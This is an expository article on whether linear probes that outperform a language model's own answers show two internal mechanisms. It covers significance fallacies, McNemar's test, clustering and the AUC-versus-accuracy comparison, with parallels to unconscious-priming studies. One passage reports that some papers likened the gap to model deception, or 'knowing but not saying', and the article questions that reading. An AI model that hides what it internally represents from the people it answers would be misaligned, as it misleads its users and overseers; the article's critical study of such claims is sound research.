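# Do probes that succeed where a language model's answers fail reveal two separate mechanisms?

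## The inference and its five premises

Researchers can record the intermediate numbers a language model computes before it produces a word. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on these recordings to predict a label such as true or false. Probes often recover the right answer from a model whose own answer is wrong or no better than a guess. Some readers take this gap as evidence of two mechanisms inside the model, one that represents the right answer and another that produces the output. Researchers in many fields similarly infer two separate processes when one effect is statistically significant and another is not.

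*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical case. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had to label short factual assertions "true" or "false". It was correct 50.4% of the time, about chance, while a linear probe on its internal states reached 71.0%. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a wider gap. One model in that study answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, although the correct answer to half of them was NO, while a probe separated the two halves almost perfectly.

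Researchers interpret such results differently. Liu and colleagues report that several earlier papers likened the gap to human deception, but they preferred the phrase "different prediction pathways". *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) goes further and describes a "two-system architecture", in which an assessor judges a problem and feeds an executor that solves it. Its evidence goes beyond a probe, because pushing the model's internal states along the direction of its apparent belief left the final solutions unchanged.

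### Significance and power

A model that guesses on 1,000 true-or-false questions will rarely score exactly 50%; its score will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, which is called the standard error. A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if a hypothesis, such as guessing, were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is guessing, a score of 54% on the 1,000-question test has a p-value of about 0.01, and a score of 53% has one of about 0.06. GPT-J's 50.4% would have a p-value of about 0.8. By convention, a result is "significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

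A nonsignificant result does not show that an effect is absent, because the test may have had little chance of finding it. A test's power is the probability, before anyone collects data, that the result will be significant if an effect of a stated size is real. A model whose true accuracy is 53% would produce a significant score about half the time on 1,000 questions and about one time in ten on 100 questions. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even if two studies of the same real effect each have 80% power, which most researchers would consider respectable, one will be significant and the other not in 32% of cases.

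### Hidden states, logits and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in many probing studies, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

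After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, its score as the next piece of text. The model converts the logits into probabilities and emits either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. For a yes/no question, the logits for YES and NO matter most, and the logit margin is the YES logit minus the NO logit. Villuri and colleagues write it as *m* = *u*·*h*, where *h* is the final hidden state and *u* is the vector for YES minus the vector for NO. If researchers restrict the model to these two words (a forced choice), a positive margin gives YES and a negative one gives NO.

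In free text the model may produce neither word, and even a correct first token doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) edited models' final scores so that the right first token scored highest in most of the cases where it previously hadn't, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

To train a probe, researchers collect hidden states from one layer for a set of items whose labels they know, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The usual probe is a logistic regression, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). It multiplies each number in the (standardised) hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and uses σ to convert the sum into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.

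A probe with 4,096 weights can nearly memorise a training set of a thousand items, so only its performance on held-out items counts. Researchers commonly divide the items into five groups, train the probe on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been the test set. Related items have to stay in the same group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all hidden states from one chain of reasoning together, because they are so similar that a probe could score well just by matching test states to training states from the same chain. If researchers also use the test items to pick the best of thirty layers, that layer will look good partly by luck.

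Most studies report the probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the threshold above which a score counts as positive.

### What counts as a separate mechanism

Two computations in one system are separate mechanisms if each can change without the other changing. The criterion comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg, who proposed in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001) to divide mental processes into parts that are "separately modifiable". Showing that two parts meet it requires one factor that changes the first but not the second, and another that changes the second but not the first. In a language model, one intervention would have to reverse the internal verdict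 on a question without changing how the model puts verdicts into words, and another would have to change the wording step without changing the verdict. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper on agents that believe against their own better judgment, notes that neuropsychologists have long relied on this two-way pattern.

The criterion does not require the two mechanisms to be in separate locations. *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models* (Kersten, 2016) describes Sternberg's modules as actions rather than actors, so the same layers could implement both mechanisms.

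Much of the evidence offered for separate mechanisms supports a weaker claim, sometimes only that two measurements disagree. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted arithmetic errors in text that five models had to continue. Their probe detected the planted error with an AUC above 0.98, but the same probe was near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. They call this pattern "knowing but not saying", but detecting an error is a different task from predicting its consequences, because a model can recover from an error. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) interprets a comparable finding more cautiously. The agents' stated estimates of whether a task was feasible did not by themselves predict how usefully they behaved on feasible tasks, and the paper treats the estimates and the behaviour as different measurements that do not establish a causal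 separation.

Other evidence shows two stages of one computation. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), small models miscounted repeated words although a linear readout could recover the correct count from the first layer onwards. A block about nine tenths of the way up the network overwrote the count with a fixed wrong number. This result locates the failure well but doesn't show whether the counting and the overwriting can each change without the other. The two stages may be separate mechanisms, but their order doesn't establish that, since any deep network has an earlier and a later part. Sternberg also points out in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that separately modifiable processes need not run in sequence.

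A third possibility is that the model represents one fact in two ways. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained one probe to predict whether a mathematics problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's written reasoning treated it as solvable. They compared the two probes' weight vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine ranged from 0.255 to 0.647 across seven models, and they concluded that knowledge and verbalization have distinct representations.

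The cosine is weak evidence even for that. The two sets of labels disagree wherever the model errs, so the two probes would differ somewhat however the model was organised. Even the lowest cosine, 0.255, indicates a good deal of overlap. It came from Llama-3.1-8B, where two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a stronger case in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They found a small set of directions in the hidden state that vary with how a model must phrase its verdict. Removing those directions from a probe raised its AUC from 0.650 to 0.802 on negated questions. But they call the result "not a mechanistic decomposition of the model's computation", and say the next step is targeted interventions on judgment and on expression.

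### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the step from a good probe and a poor answer to two mechanisms needs five premises:

1. The probe's result and the output's result differ.
2. They differ in how much information they carry about the right answer, on a single scale of measurement.
3. The output lacks the information that the probe recovers.
4. The probe's success reflects something that the model itself computed.
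5. A difference of this kind requires two mechanisms.

The premises need to be examined separately and in this order, because each assumes the earlier ones and requires a different kind of evidence.

Premise 1 is statistical, and the fallacy about significance applies to it. In a 2005 blog post, *the difference*, the statistician Andrew Gelman described researchers who compare a significant effect with a nonsignificant one and then explain a difference they never tested. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that even p-values as far apart as 0.2 and 0.005 are quite compatible with two runs of the same experiment. The remedy is an interaction test, a single test of whether the two effects differ.

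Many probing results would easily pass this test. On 1,000 questions, GPT-J's gap of 20.6 points would be about ten standard errors wide. A larger sample makes the gap's existence more certain, but it doesn't support the other four premises, which concern what the gap consists of and where it comes from.

Accuracy depends both on how much information a probe or model has about the right answer and on where its threshold is placed (premise 2). A probe learns its constant *b* from labelled examples, so its threshold ends up in a sensible place. A model under forced choice has to switch from NO to YES at a margin of zero, wherever its margins lie. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

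Premise 3 depends on what "the output" includes. A one-word answer conveys very little, but the logit margin behind it is a graded score that anyone with access to the model's probabilities can read without a probe. If a model answers YES every time, its answers carry no information, but its logit margins may still be higher on the questions where YES is correct.

Training on labels also gives the probe an advantage over the model, which bears on premise 4. GPT-J answered with no examples, while its probe had learned from a whole training set. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT2-XL, on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the original model's probe by 4.0 points on the factual assertions and 6.9 on science questions, but fell 1.7 points short on a third dataset. Some of a probe's lead may therefore come from its training. Even if a probe has found a real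 feature of the hidden state, that does not show that the model uses it.

If the model computed the answer but its output scores lack it, the cause could be two mechanisms or a single process whose result is lost before it reaches the output. Premise 5 therefore needs its own argument. Sternberg's distinction between pure and composite measures explains part of the difficulty. A pure measure reflects only one part of a process. A model's answer is a composite measure because it depends on both the verdict and the step that turns the verdict into a word. Inference from a composite measure usually requires a tested rule for how the parts combine.

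In four of six comparisons, a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone, so the two make partly different mistakes. But one of the two "pathways" ends in the probe, a classifier that Liu and colleagues built and attached themselves, so its mistakes cannot show how many mechanisms the model has.

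## Why "significant here, not significant there" does not show a difference

Researchers often support premise 1, that the probe's accuracy differs from the output's, by testing each against chance. But a direct comparison may find no significant difference between the two, even when only the probe's accuracy is significantly above 50%.

The best-known illustration comes from a 2006 article by Gelman and the statistician Hal Stern. Born (2019), in *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, turned its numbers into a classroom example about two imaginary drugs for mice with a nerve disease. Drug A lets the mice stay on a rotating rod 25 seconds longer and drug B 10 seconds longer, each with a standard error of 10 seconds. The p-values are 0.012 for drug A and 0.32 for drug B. When Born asks a class whether drug A is significantly better than drug B, most students vote yes.

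The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. The difference is barely larger than its standard error, and its p-value is 0.29.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* quotes Gelman and Stern's point that a small, nonsignificant change in an effect can produce a large change in its p-value. Drug B's p-value is about 27 times drug A's, yet chance could easily produce the difference between their estimated effects.

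### How often equal effects look different

Suppose two effects are equal and a separate, independent test of each has power π. The first test is significant and the second is not with probability π(1 − π). The reverse outcome has the same probability, so exactly one of the two tests is significant with probability 2π(1 − π). This is 50% when the power is 0.5 and 32% when it is 0.8, as Greenland and colleagues report. A valid test of the difference would give a false alarm only 5% of the time.

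Bland and Altman (2011) derived this formula for clinical trials in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* and checked it by simulation. They generated 10,000 trials in which two groups of 30 patients had the same true mean improvement and the test within each group had 75% power. In 37.1% of the trials, one group improved significantly and the other did not. A direct comparison of the groups was significant in 4.6% of the trials.

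They returned to the problem because of a widely publicised trial of an "anti-ageing" skin cream. Wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with the placebo (p = 0.11). The trial's investigators concluded that the cream worked, although they acknowledged that the difference between the two groups was not significant.

A probe and the model's output are usually tested on the same items, so the two tests are not independent. If their verdicts (significant or not) have a correlation of *r*, the error rate becomes 2π(1 − π)(1 − *r*), which is lower when the probe and the output tend to be correct on the same items.

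*Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for obesity and nutrition researchers, warns that comparing significance this way can produce false positives more than 50% of the time when the groups differ in size. Suppose a probe and a model's answers are both truly 55% accurate, but researchers score the probe on 1,000 items and grade only 100 free-text answers by hand. Usually the probe's result will be significant but not the result for the answers. If the two tests are independent, exactly one will be significant about three quarters of the time.

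### How common the error is

*Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals for the error of inferring that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. In 157 of the articles, two effects were compared in a way that might have led to this error. Of these, 78 used the correct procedure and 79 did not. The paper also reviewed 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience and found at least 25 that made the error and none that compared effect sizes correctly.

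Later surveys focus on claims that a treatment affects males and females differently. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) found 53 articles that made such a claim. Only 16 reported a significant interaction test, while 24 relied on separate results for each sex. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles that made the claim in their titles. Of these, 48 supported it with an appropriate test, and 111 inferred it from separate p-values. Another 18 made the claim despite a non-significant interaction test. Articles in highly ranked journals did no better than the rest.

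These percentages don't show that the practice has become worse since 2011, because the later surveys counted only articles that claimed a difference. A wrong procedure can also still lead to a correct conclusion. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that about a third of the erroneous articles would have passed a proper test, in some cases because the difference was enormous. They could not tell for the rest. Olivier and colleagues cite a reanalysis of clinical-trial data that ran the missing tests for 66 claimed sex differences and found 27 of them significant.

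Separate tests can also hide a real difference. If a probe gets 113 of 200 items right and the output gets 87 right, neither score differs significantly from chance (p = 0.07 for each). But the scores are 13 percentage points apart, and even a test that treats them as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01.

### One pair of scores, two conclusions

Suppose a probe classifies 116 of 200 true-or-false statements correctly and the model's forced-choice answers are correct on 108. The probe's 58% accuracy is significantly above chance (p = 0.02), but the model's 54% is not (p = 0.26). Whether the difference between them is significant depends on how often the probe and the model are correct on the same statements, which these totals don't show. The table shows two possibilities.

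| | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the output right | Both wrong | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose agreement | 70 | 46 | 38 | 46 | 0.38 |
| Close agreement | 107 | 9 | 1 | 83 | 0.01 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items. The test uses only the items that the probe gets right and the output gets wrong, or the reverse, because the other items don't show which is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. A split of 46 to 38 would be unsurprising in 84 tosses, whereas a split of 9 to 1 would be unusual in ten.

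If *b* items favour the probe and *c* favour the output, the test statistic is *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). This is 8/√84 ≈ 0.9 under loose agreement and 8/√10 ≈ 2.5 under close agreement. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test for a similar comparison, between two ways of scoring one model on the same items. It applies a common correction that subtracts 1 from the size of *b* − *c*, which would raise the p-value in the close-agreement case from 0.01 to 0.03. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the correction. They calculated how often the corrected test would find a nonexistent difference in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The average was 1.9% rather than the intended 5%, so the test also misses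 more real differences than necessary. They recommend either the uncorrected test or a "mid-p" version based on exact coin-toss probabilities, which gives 0.01 here.

Even in large samples, which version of the test is used can matter if the result is close to the threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models that differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 items. The uncorrected test gave a p-value of 0.049, and an exact version gave 0.054.

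A confidence interval is more informative than either p-value. A 95% interval contains the values that a test at the 5% level would not reject, and it usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The probe leads by 4 points in both rows of the table, but the interval runs from −5 to 13 points under loose agreement and from 1 to 7 points under close agreement. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the item-by-item difference with its standard error whenever two models answer the same questions. The same advice applies when comparing a probe with an output.

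Agreement also affects how many items a study needs. For 80% power, Kotawala uses the formula *N* = (1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where δ is the true gap and σ² is the variance of the item-by-item difference. That difference is 1 when only the probe is right, −1 when only the output is right and 0 otherwise. To detect a gap of 4 points, a study would need about 2,050 items under loose agreement and about 240 under close agreement.

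### Related items and repeated tests

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. But many datasets contain several versions of one fact, or several questions about one passage, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too. If every version of a fact has the same result, five versions provide no more evidence than one.

Suppose the 200 statements are 40 facts, each worded five ways. In the close-agreement case, the probe's nine extra successes might be all five wordings of one fact and four of another, and the output's one extra success might be on a third. The probe then leads on two facts and trails on one. Clustering the standard error by fact, which allows for correlation among wordings of the same fact, raises it from 1.6 points to 3.2. The p-value for the 4-point gap then rises from 0.01 to about 0.2.

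The adjustment is often large. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered errors were three times as large, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%.

Kotawala found that clustering could also change conclusions about rankings. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for the test to detect reliably. When Kotawala grouped the questions by subject, six of the gaps were too small.

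Researchers can also draw thousands of random samples from the data and measure how much the gap varies across them. This method works for measures such as the AUC, which McNemar's test does not work for. They have to resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does by drawing questions rather than individual paraphrases. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

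Free-text answers add noise if the model samples its words at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's scores can differ more between two runs than the published gap between two models. Miller suggests averaging several answers to each question or, when the answer is a single token, using the model's probabilities directly. The probe varies too, because a different training set would give it different weights. McNemar's test does not account for this variation because it treats the probe as fixed.

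Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing every pair among *K* models takes *K*(*K* − 1)/2 tests. A probing study may similarly test every layer of every model. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate and no difference is real, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

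### What a nonsignificant result leaves open

In the 200-item example, the output's accuracy of 54% was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, but its 95% interval runs from 47% to 61%. Born teaches a simple way to illustrate such an interval, the "counternull", which is the value as far above the estimate as the null hypothesis is below it. Here the counternull is 58%, the same as the probe's score. The data are as compatible with the output having that accuracy as with it guessing.

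Researchers often interpret a nonsignificant result as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant result. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles interpret the result this way, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. Their broad definition also counted milder statements, such as that two groups were "similar". Studies of unconscious priming can make the same mistake when they infer from a nonsignificant test that people did not see a stimulus.

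An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. Researchers choose a margin within which they would consider an effect too small to matter, such as 5 points on either side of chance. They then test whether the true accuracy is above 45% and whether it is below 55%. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Researchers need to choose the margin before they see the data, because a wide enough margin would make almost any result count as equivalent. None of the articles that Murphy and colleagues examined stated the smallest effect that would matter.

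With 200 items, no result could pass this test. Even with exactly 100 correct answers, the 90% interval would extend 5.8 points in each direction. A model that guessed at random would need to answer about 860 items to have an 80% chance of passing. Under loose agreement, the 90% interval for the gap between the probe and the output runs from about −3.5 to 11.5 points, so it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence within 5 points.

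A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it can favour the null hypothesis as well as count against it. Born gives an artificial example in which a significance test would reject the null hypothesis, with a p-value below 0.01, even though the result is eight times more probable under the null hypothesis than under the alternative. A researcher who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the null hypothesis a probability of 89%.

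How strongly the output's 108 correct answers favour guessing depends on the alternative. If the alternative is that the output's true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, with all values equally likely, they favour guessing by about 6 to 1. But few people would expect a weak model to score 95%, or 5%. If the alternative covers only accuracies between 50% and 60%, the same answers favour the alternative by about 1.4 to 1, which is very weak evidence. A larger sample can give stronger evidence. If GPT-J's 50.4% came from 1,000 questions, it would favour guessing over the narrower alternative by about 4 to 1.

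### Where the fallacy has less force

All this matters little for gaps as wide as GPT-J's. On 5,000 items, a lead of 20 points would be clearly significant even if clustering tripled its standard error. In Villuri and colleagues' study, one model answered YES to all 1,200 questions. A perfect probe with a sensible threshold would be right on 600 items that the model's output got wrong, and wrong on none that it got right. Any version of McNemar's test would find that difference significant.

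The fallacy is more likely to affect finer claims, such as that a probe beats the output in one model but not in another, or that correctness probes work on facts but not on mathematics. The first claim compares two gaps, each with its own error. Suppose a study finds the 9-to-1 split on 200 factual statements and a 5-to-3 split on 200 mathematical ones. The probe's lead is 4 points on the facts, which is significant, and 1 point on the mathematics, which is not. The two leads differ by 3 points, with a standard error of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.15.

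Testing whether a gap differs between two conditions takes much more data than testing whether there is a gap overall. If a study divides a fixed number of items equally between the conditions, the difference between the two gaps has about twice the standard error of the overall gap. The study would need about four times as many items to detect a difference as large as the overall gap with the same power.

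## Putting the probe and the output on one scale

An AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 69% can correspond to the same amount of information. Premise 2 is that the probe and the output carry different amounts of information about the right answer, so testing it requires putting both results on one scale. Psychologists who study unconscious perception have the same problem when they compare people's answers about a barely visible stimulus (a direct measure) with the stimulus's influence on something else, such as reaction time (an indirect measure).

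### The standard reasoning in priming research

A 1998 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues is typical. Participants saw a number, called the prime, for 43 milliseconds between two masks of random letters. They then saw a clearly visible number, the target. When asked directly about the prime, they did only slightly better than chance. But when they had to decide quickly whether the target was smaller or larger than 5, they were about 24 milliseconds faster if the prime was on the same side of 5 as the target. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that participants had processed the prime unconsciously.

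In *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020) call this inference the "standard reasoning" and divide it into two steps. Researchers first infer that reaction times carry more information about the prime than the answers do, an "indirect task advantage". They then attribute this advantage to unconscious processing. Meyen and colleagues criticize only the first step, so their argument doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

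The argument from probes has the same structure, with the model's answer as the direct measure and the probe's score as the indirect one.

### Birth weights and probe scores

Meyen and colleagues illustrate the error with newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, but the means are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart (*d*′ = 0.25), so the two distributions overlap heavily. Someone who guessed each baby's sex from its weight, using the best cut-off, would be right about 55% of the time.

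Now suppose the same person reports the weights, and a researcher compares the averages for 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys. The standard error of the difference is √(2/3,000) ≈ 0.026 standard deviations, so the difference is nearly ten standard errors and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰. Under the standard reasoning, the guesses would be evidence of poor information and the averages evidence of good information, although both come from the same weights. More babies would make the difference in averages clearer, but the guesses would still be 55% correct.

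A probe's result can mislead in the same way. Suppose a probe scores 3,000 true and 3,000 false statements, and the true ones score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. The p-value is again below 10⁻²⁰, but the probe can classify only 55% of the statements correctly. Suppose also that the model's forced-choice answers are 55% correct, but researchers check too few of them to get a significant result. A paper could then report that the hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones while the answers are at chance.

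This is partly the error that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues counted in neuroscience papers, but it also arises because the two measures are different. The test on the averages checks whether the two classes differ at all, while the percentage of correct answers measures how well someone can classify a single case. Meyen and colleagues point out that replacing significance tests with Bayes factors would not help, because researchers would still be asking the wrong question about the indirect measure.

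The standard reasoning would be valid if the direct measure carried no information at all, because even a tiny priming effect requires some information. But researchers can only estimate the direct measure's sensitivity, always with some error. Even if the direct measure were truly at chance, the indirect measure's advantage might be trivial, such as 51% against 50%.

Even with equal numbers of items, yes-or-no answers give a test less power than graded scores do. On all 6,000 statements, an accuracy of 55% would be 7.7 standard errors above chance, compared with 9.7 for the difference in average scores. For weak signals like this one, a test on answers needs about 1.6 times as many items as a test on scores for equally strong evidence.

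### Converting between d′, accuracy and AUC

If the scores for true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same spread, *d*′ determines both the best possible accuracy and the AUC. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the best threshold is halfway between the two means, *d*′/2 standard deviations from each. The best accuracy is therefore Φ(*d*′/2), the probability that a statement of either kind falls on the correct side.

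The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. The difference between their scores has a mean of *d*′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add, so the AUC is Φ(*d*′/√2).

| *d*′ | Best accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |

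AUC is higher than accuracy whenever *d*′ is above zero, and the gap is widest, at 8.3 points, when *d*′ is about 1.7. Comparing a probe's AUC with an output's accuracy therefore favours the probe even if both have the same amount of information. The probe that Liu and colleagues trained on GPT-J was 71% accurate, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78. Reporting that AUC beside GPT-J's accuracy of 50.4% would have made the gap look seven points wider. Jang and colleagues raised a probe's AUC on negated questions from 0.650 to 0.802, which is equivalent to raising its accuracy from about 61% to 73%.

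A badly placed threshold makes the comparison even less fair to the output. Suppose a model answers YES to 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones, so it is right 65% of the time. Its sensitivity is *d*′ = Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.60) ≈ 1.03, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With a better threshold, it would be right 70% of the time. The formula *d*′ = 2Φ⁻¹(accuracy) is simpler, but it is correct only when the threshold is in the middle. If a model answers YES to everything, neither formula can recover its sensitivity from the answers.

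Researchers can compare the measures fairly in two ways. They can turn the probe's scores into yes-or-no verdicts and compare *d*′ values or, if both thresholds are well placed, accuracies. Or they can compare the probe's AUC with the AUC of the logit margin. The second method needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, a probe's AUC is the same whether the scores are probabilities or the sums used to calculate them. The conversions in the table, however, assume normal distributions with equal spread, so they are approximate for real probes.

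### What fair comparisons found

Reaction times are continuous, so priming researchers need a way to turn them into classifications. Meyen and colleagues use a median split. They label each participant's faster trials "congruent" (the prime and target belonged to the same category) and the slower ones "incongruent", then count how often the labels are right. When there are equal numbers of both kinds of trial, the median is the best threshold under typical conditions, so this method gives the indirect measure its best chance of showing an advantage.

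*Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney, 2014) was one of the first studies to be reanalysed in this way. Participants watched videos of suspects who all denied stealing a $100 bill, although half of them had taken it. The participants' judgments of who was lying were 49.6% correct. They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful", each shown after a photograph of a suspect had appeared very briefly, and were faster when the word matched whether the suspect had lied. Ten Brinke and colleagues concluded that indirect measures detected lies more accurately than direct ones.

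Franz and von Luxburg (2015) used the same reaction times to classify the suspects and were correct 50.6% of the time, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The standard error for the viewers' judgments was 1.4 points. Accuracy was about two standard errors above chance for the reaction-time classifications but not for the judgments, and the one-point difference between them was not significant. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, Franz and von Luxburg tried a range of thresholds and accuracy was always close to chance. The journal invited ten Brinke and colleagues to respond. They declined, but said they hoped experts would refine the methods for comparing conscious and nonconscious classification.

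Meyen and colleagues also repeated the behavioural part of Dehaene's experiment, with 24 participants and 256 trials in each task. They found the usual priming effect (12 milliseconds, *p* < 0.001). On a common scale, the two measures were nearly the same, with a *d*′ of 0.26 for the answers and 0.25 for the reaction times. The 95% confidence interval for the reaction times' advantage over the answers ran from −0.15 to 0.12, so any advantage was probably worth less than three percentage points of accuracy.

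Unlike in the original experiment, the direct answers were significantly better than chance. Meyen and colleagues then kept only seven participants, with 112 trials each, to match the original sample. The result was no longer significant (p = 0.085), although the estimated *d*′ was slightly higher, at 0.31. The original null result may therefore have been due to low statistical power.

Data from individual trials are often unavailable for older studies, so Meyen and colleagues worked out how to estimate *d*′ from the published *t* statistic, which is the average priming effect divided by its standard error. Apart from a correction for small samples, the formula is *d*′ = *t*√((*q*² + 4/*K*)/*N*), where *N* is the number of participants, *K* is the number of trials per participant, and *q*² compares the variation between participants with the variation within them. The square root adjusts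 for the size of the study, since *t* grows with it even if the sensitivity stays the same. In Dehaene's experiment, *t* was 6.12 with 12 participants and 512 trials each, which gives a *d*′ of only 0.29, compared with 0.2 for the direct answers.

They applied the method to 15 influential studies that had claimed an indirect advantage in 44 comparisons. Only eight comparisons showed a significant indirect advantage, one showed a significant direct advantage, and the other 35 were inconclusive. No study had a significant indirect advantage in every condition where it had claimed one. The analysis favored the original claims, for example by using the largest plausible value of *q*², which increases the estimated sensitivity of the indirect measure.

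The two measures may still have differed in sensitivity in the 35 inconclusive comparisons. For Dehaene's experiment, the interval for the advantage runs from −0.18 to 0.35, so the advantage could still be fairly large. Meyen and colleagues conclude that the studies lack the evidence claimed for them, but not that unconscious priming never happens.

*Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) reports three new experiments designed to find an advantage if there was one. The first had 18 participants and about 91% power to detect a difference of 0.25 in *d*′, roughly the gap between 50% and 55% accuracy. Sensitivity was 0.23 for the direct answers and 0.27 for the reaction times, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.5).

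The other two experiments varied how visible the prime was. In the second, Zerweck and colleagues used eight levels of contrast. As the contrast rose, the direct answers improved much faster than the indirect measure. At the fifth level, participants identified 70% of the primes correctly, but a median split of their reaction times classified only 53.5% of the trials correctly.

The third experiment varied how long the prime was visible. At 40 milliseconds, the reaction times were significantly informative (p = 0.007) and the direct answers were not (p = 0.12), even though *d*′ was 0.17 for both, so separate tests can be misleading. The direct result was less certain partly because participants completed only about half as many trials in the direct task.

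### A case where the advantage survived

The most recent direct comparison found evidence for unconscious priming, which the earlier ones had not. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, tested six people over several sessions and analysed each person separately. The prime was an arrow shown for 12.5 milliseconds, and the mask was a larger arrow that appeared 12.5 to 75 milliseconds after the prime's onset. In alternate blocks, participants either reported the prime's direction or responded quickly to the mask's.

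The study addressed several common objections. Participants practised the direct task thoroughly, so poor answers were less likely to reflect confusion about it. Some trials used an easy interval of 300 milliseconds to discourage people from giving up. Both tasks had the same number of trials, at least 3,360 per person. The researchers split reaction times at the median and compared the two measures in a single statistical model.

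All six participants showed an indirect advantage at one or more of the short intervals. In three of them, separate tests also favoured chance-level answers about the prime at some of the same intervals, and Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues count these three as evidence of unconscious priming. At 300 milliseconds, the direct answers were more sensitive in all six, so the method did not simply favour the indirect measure.

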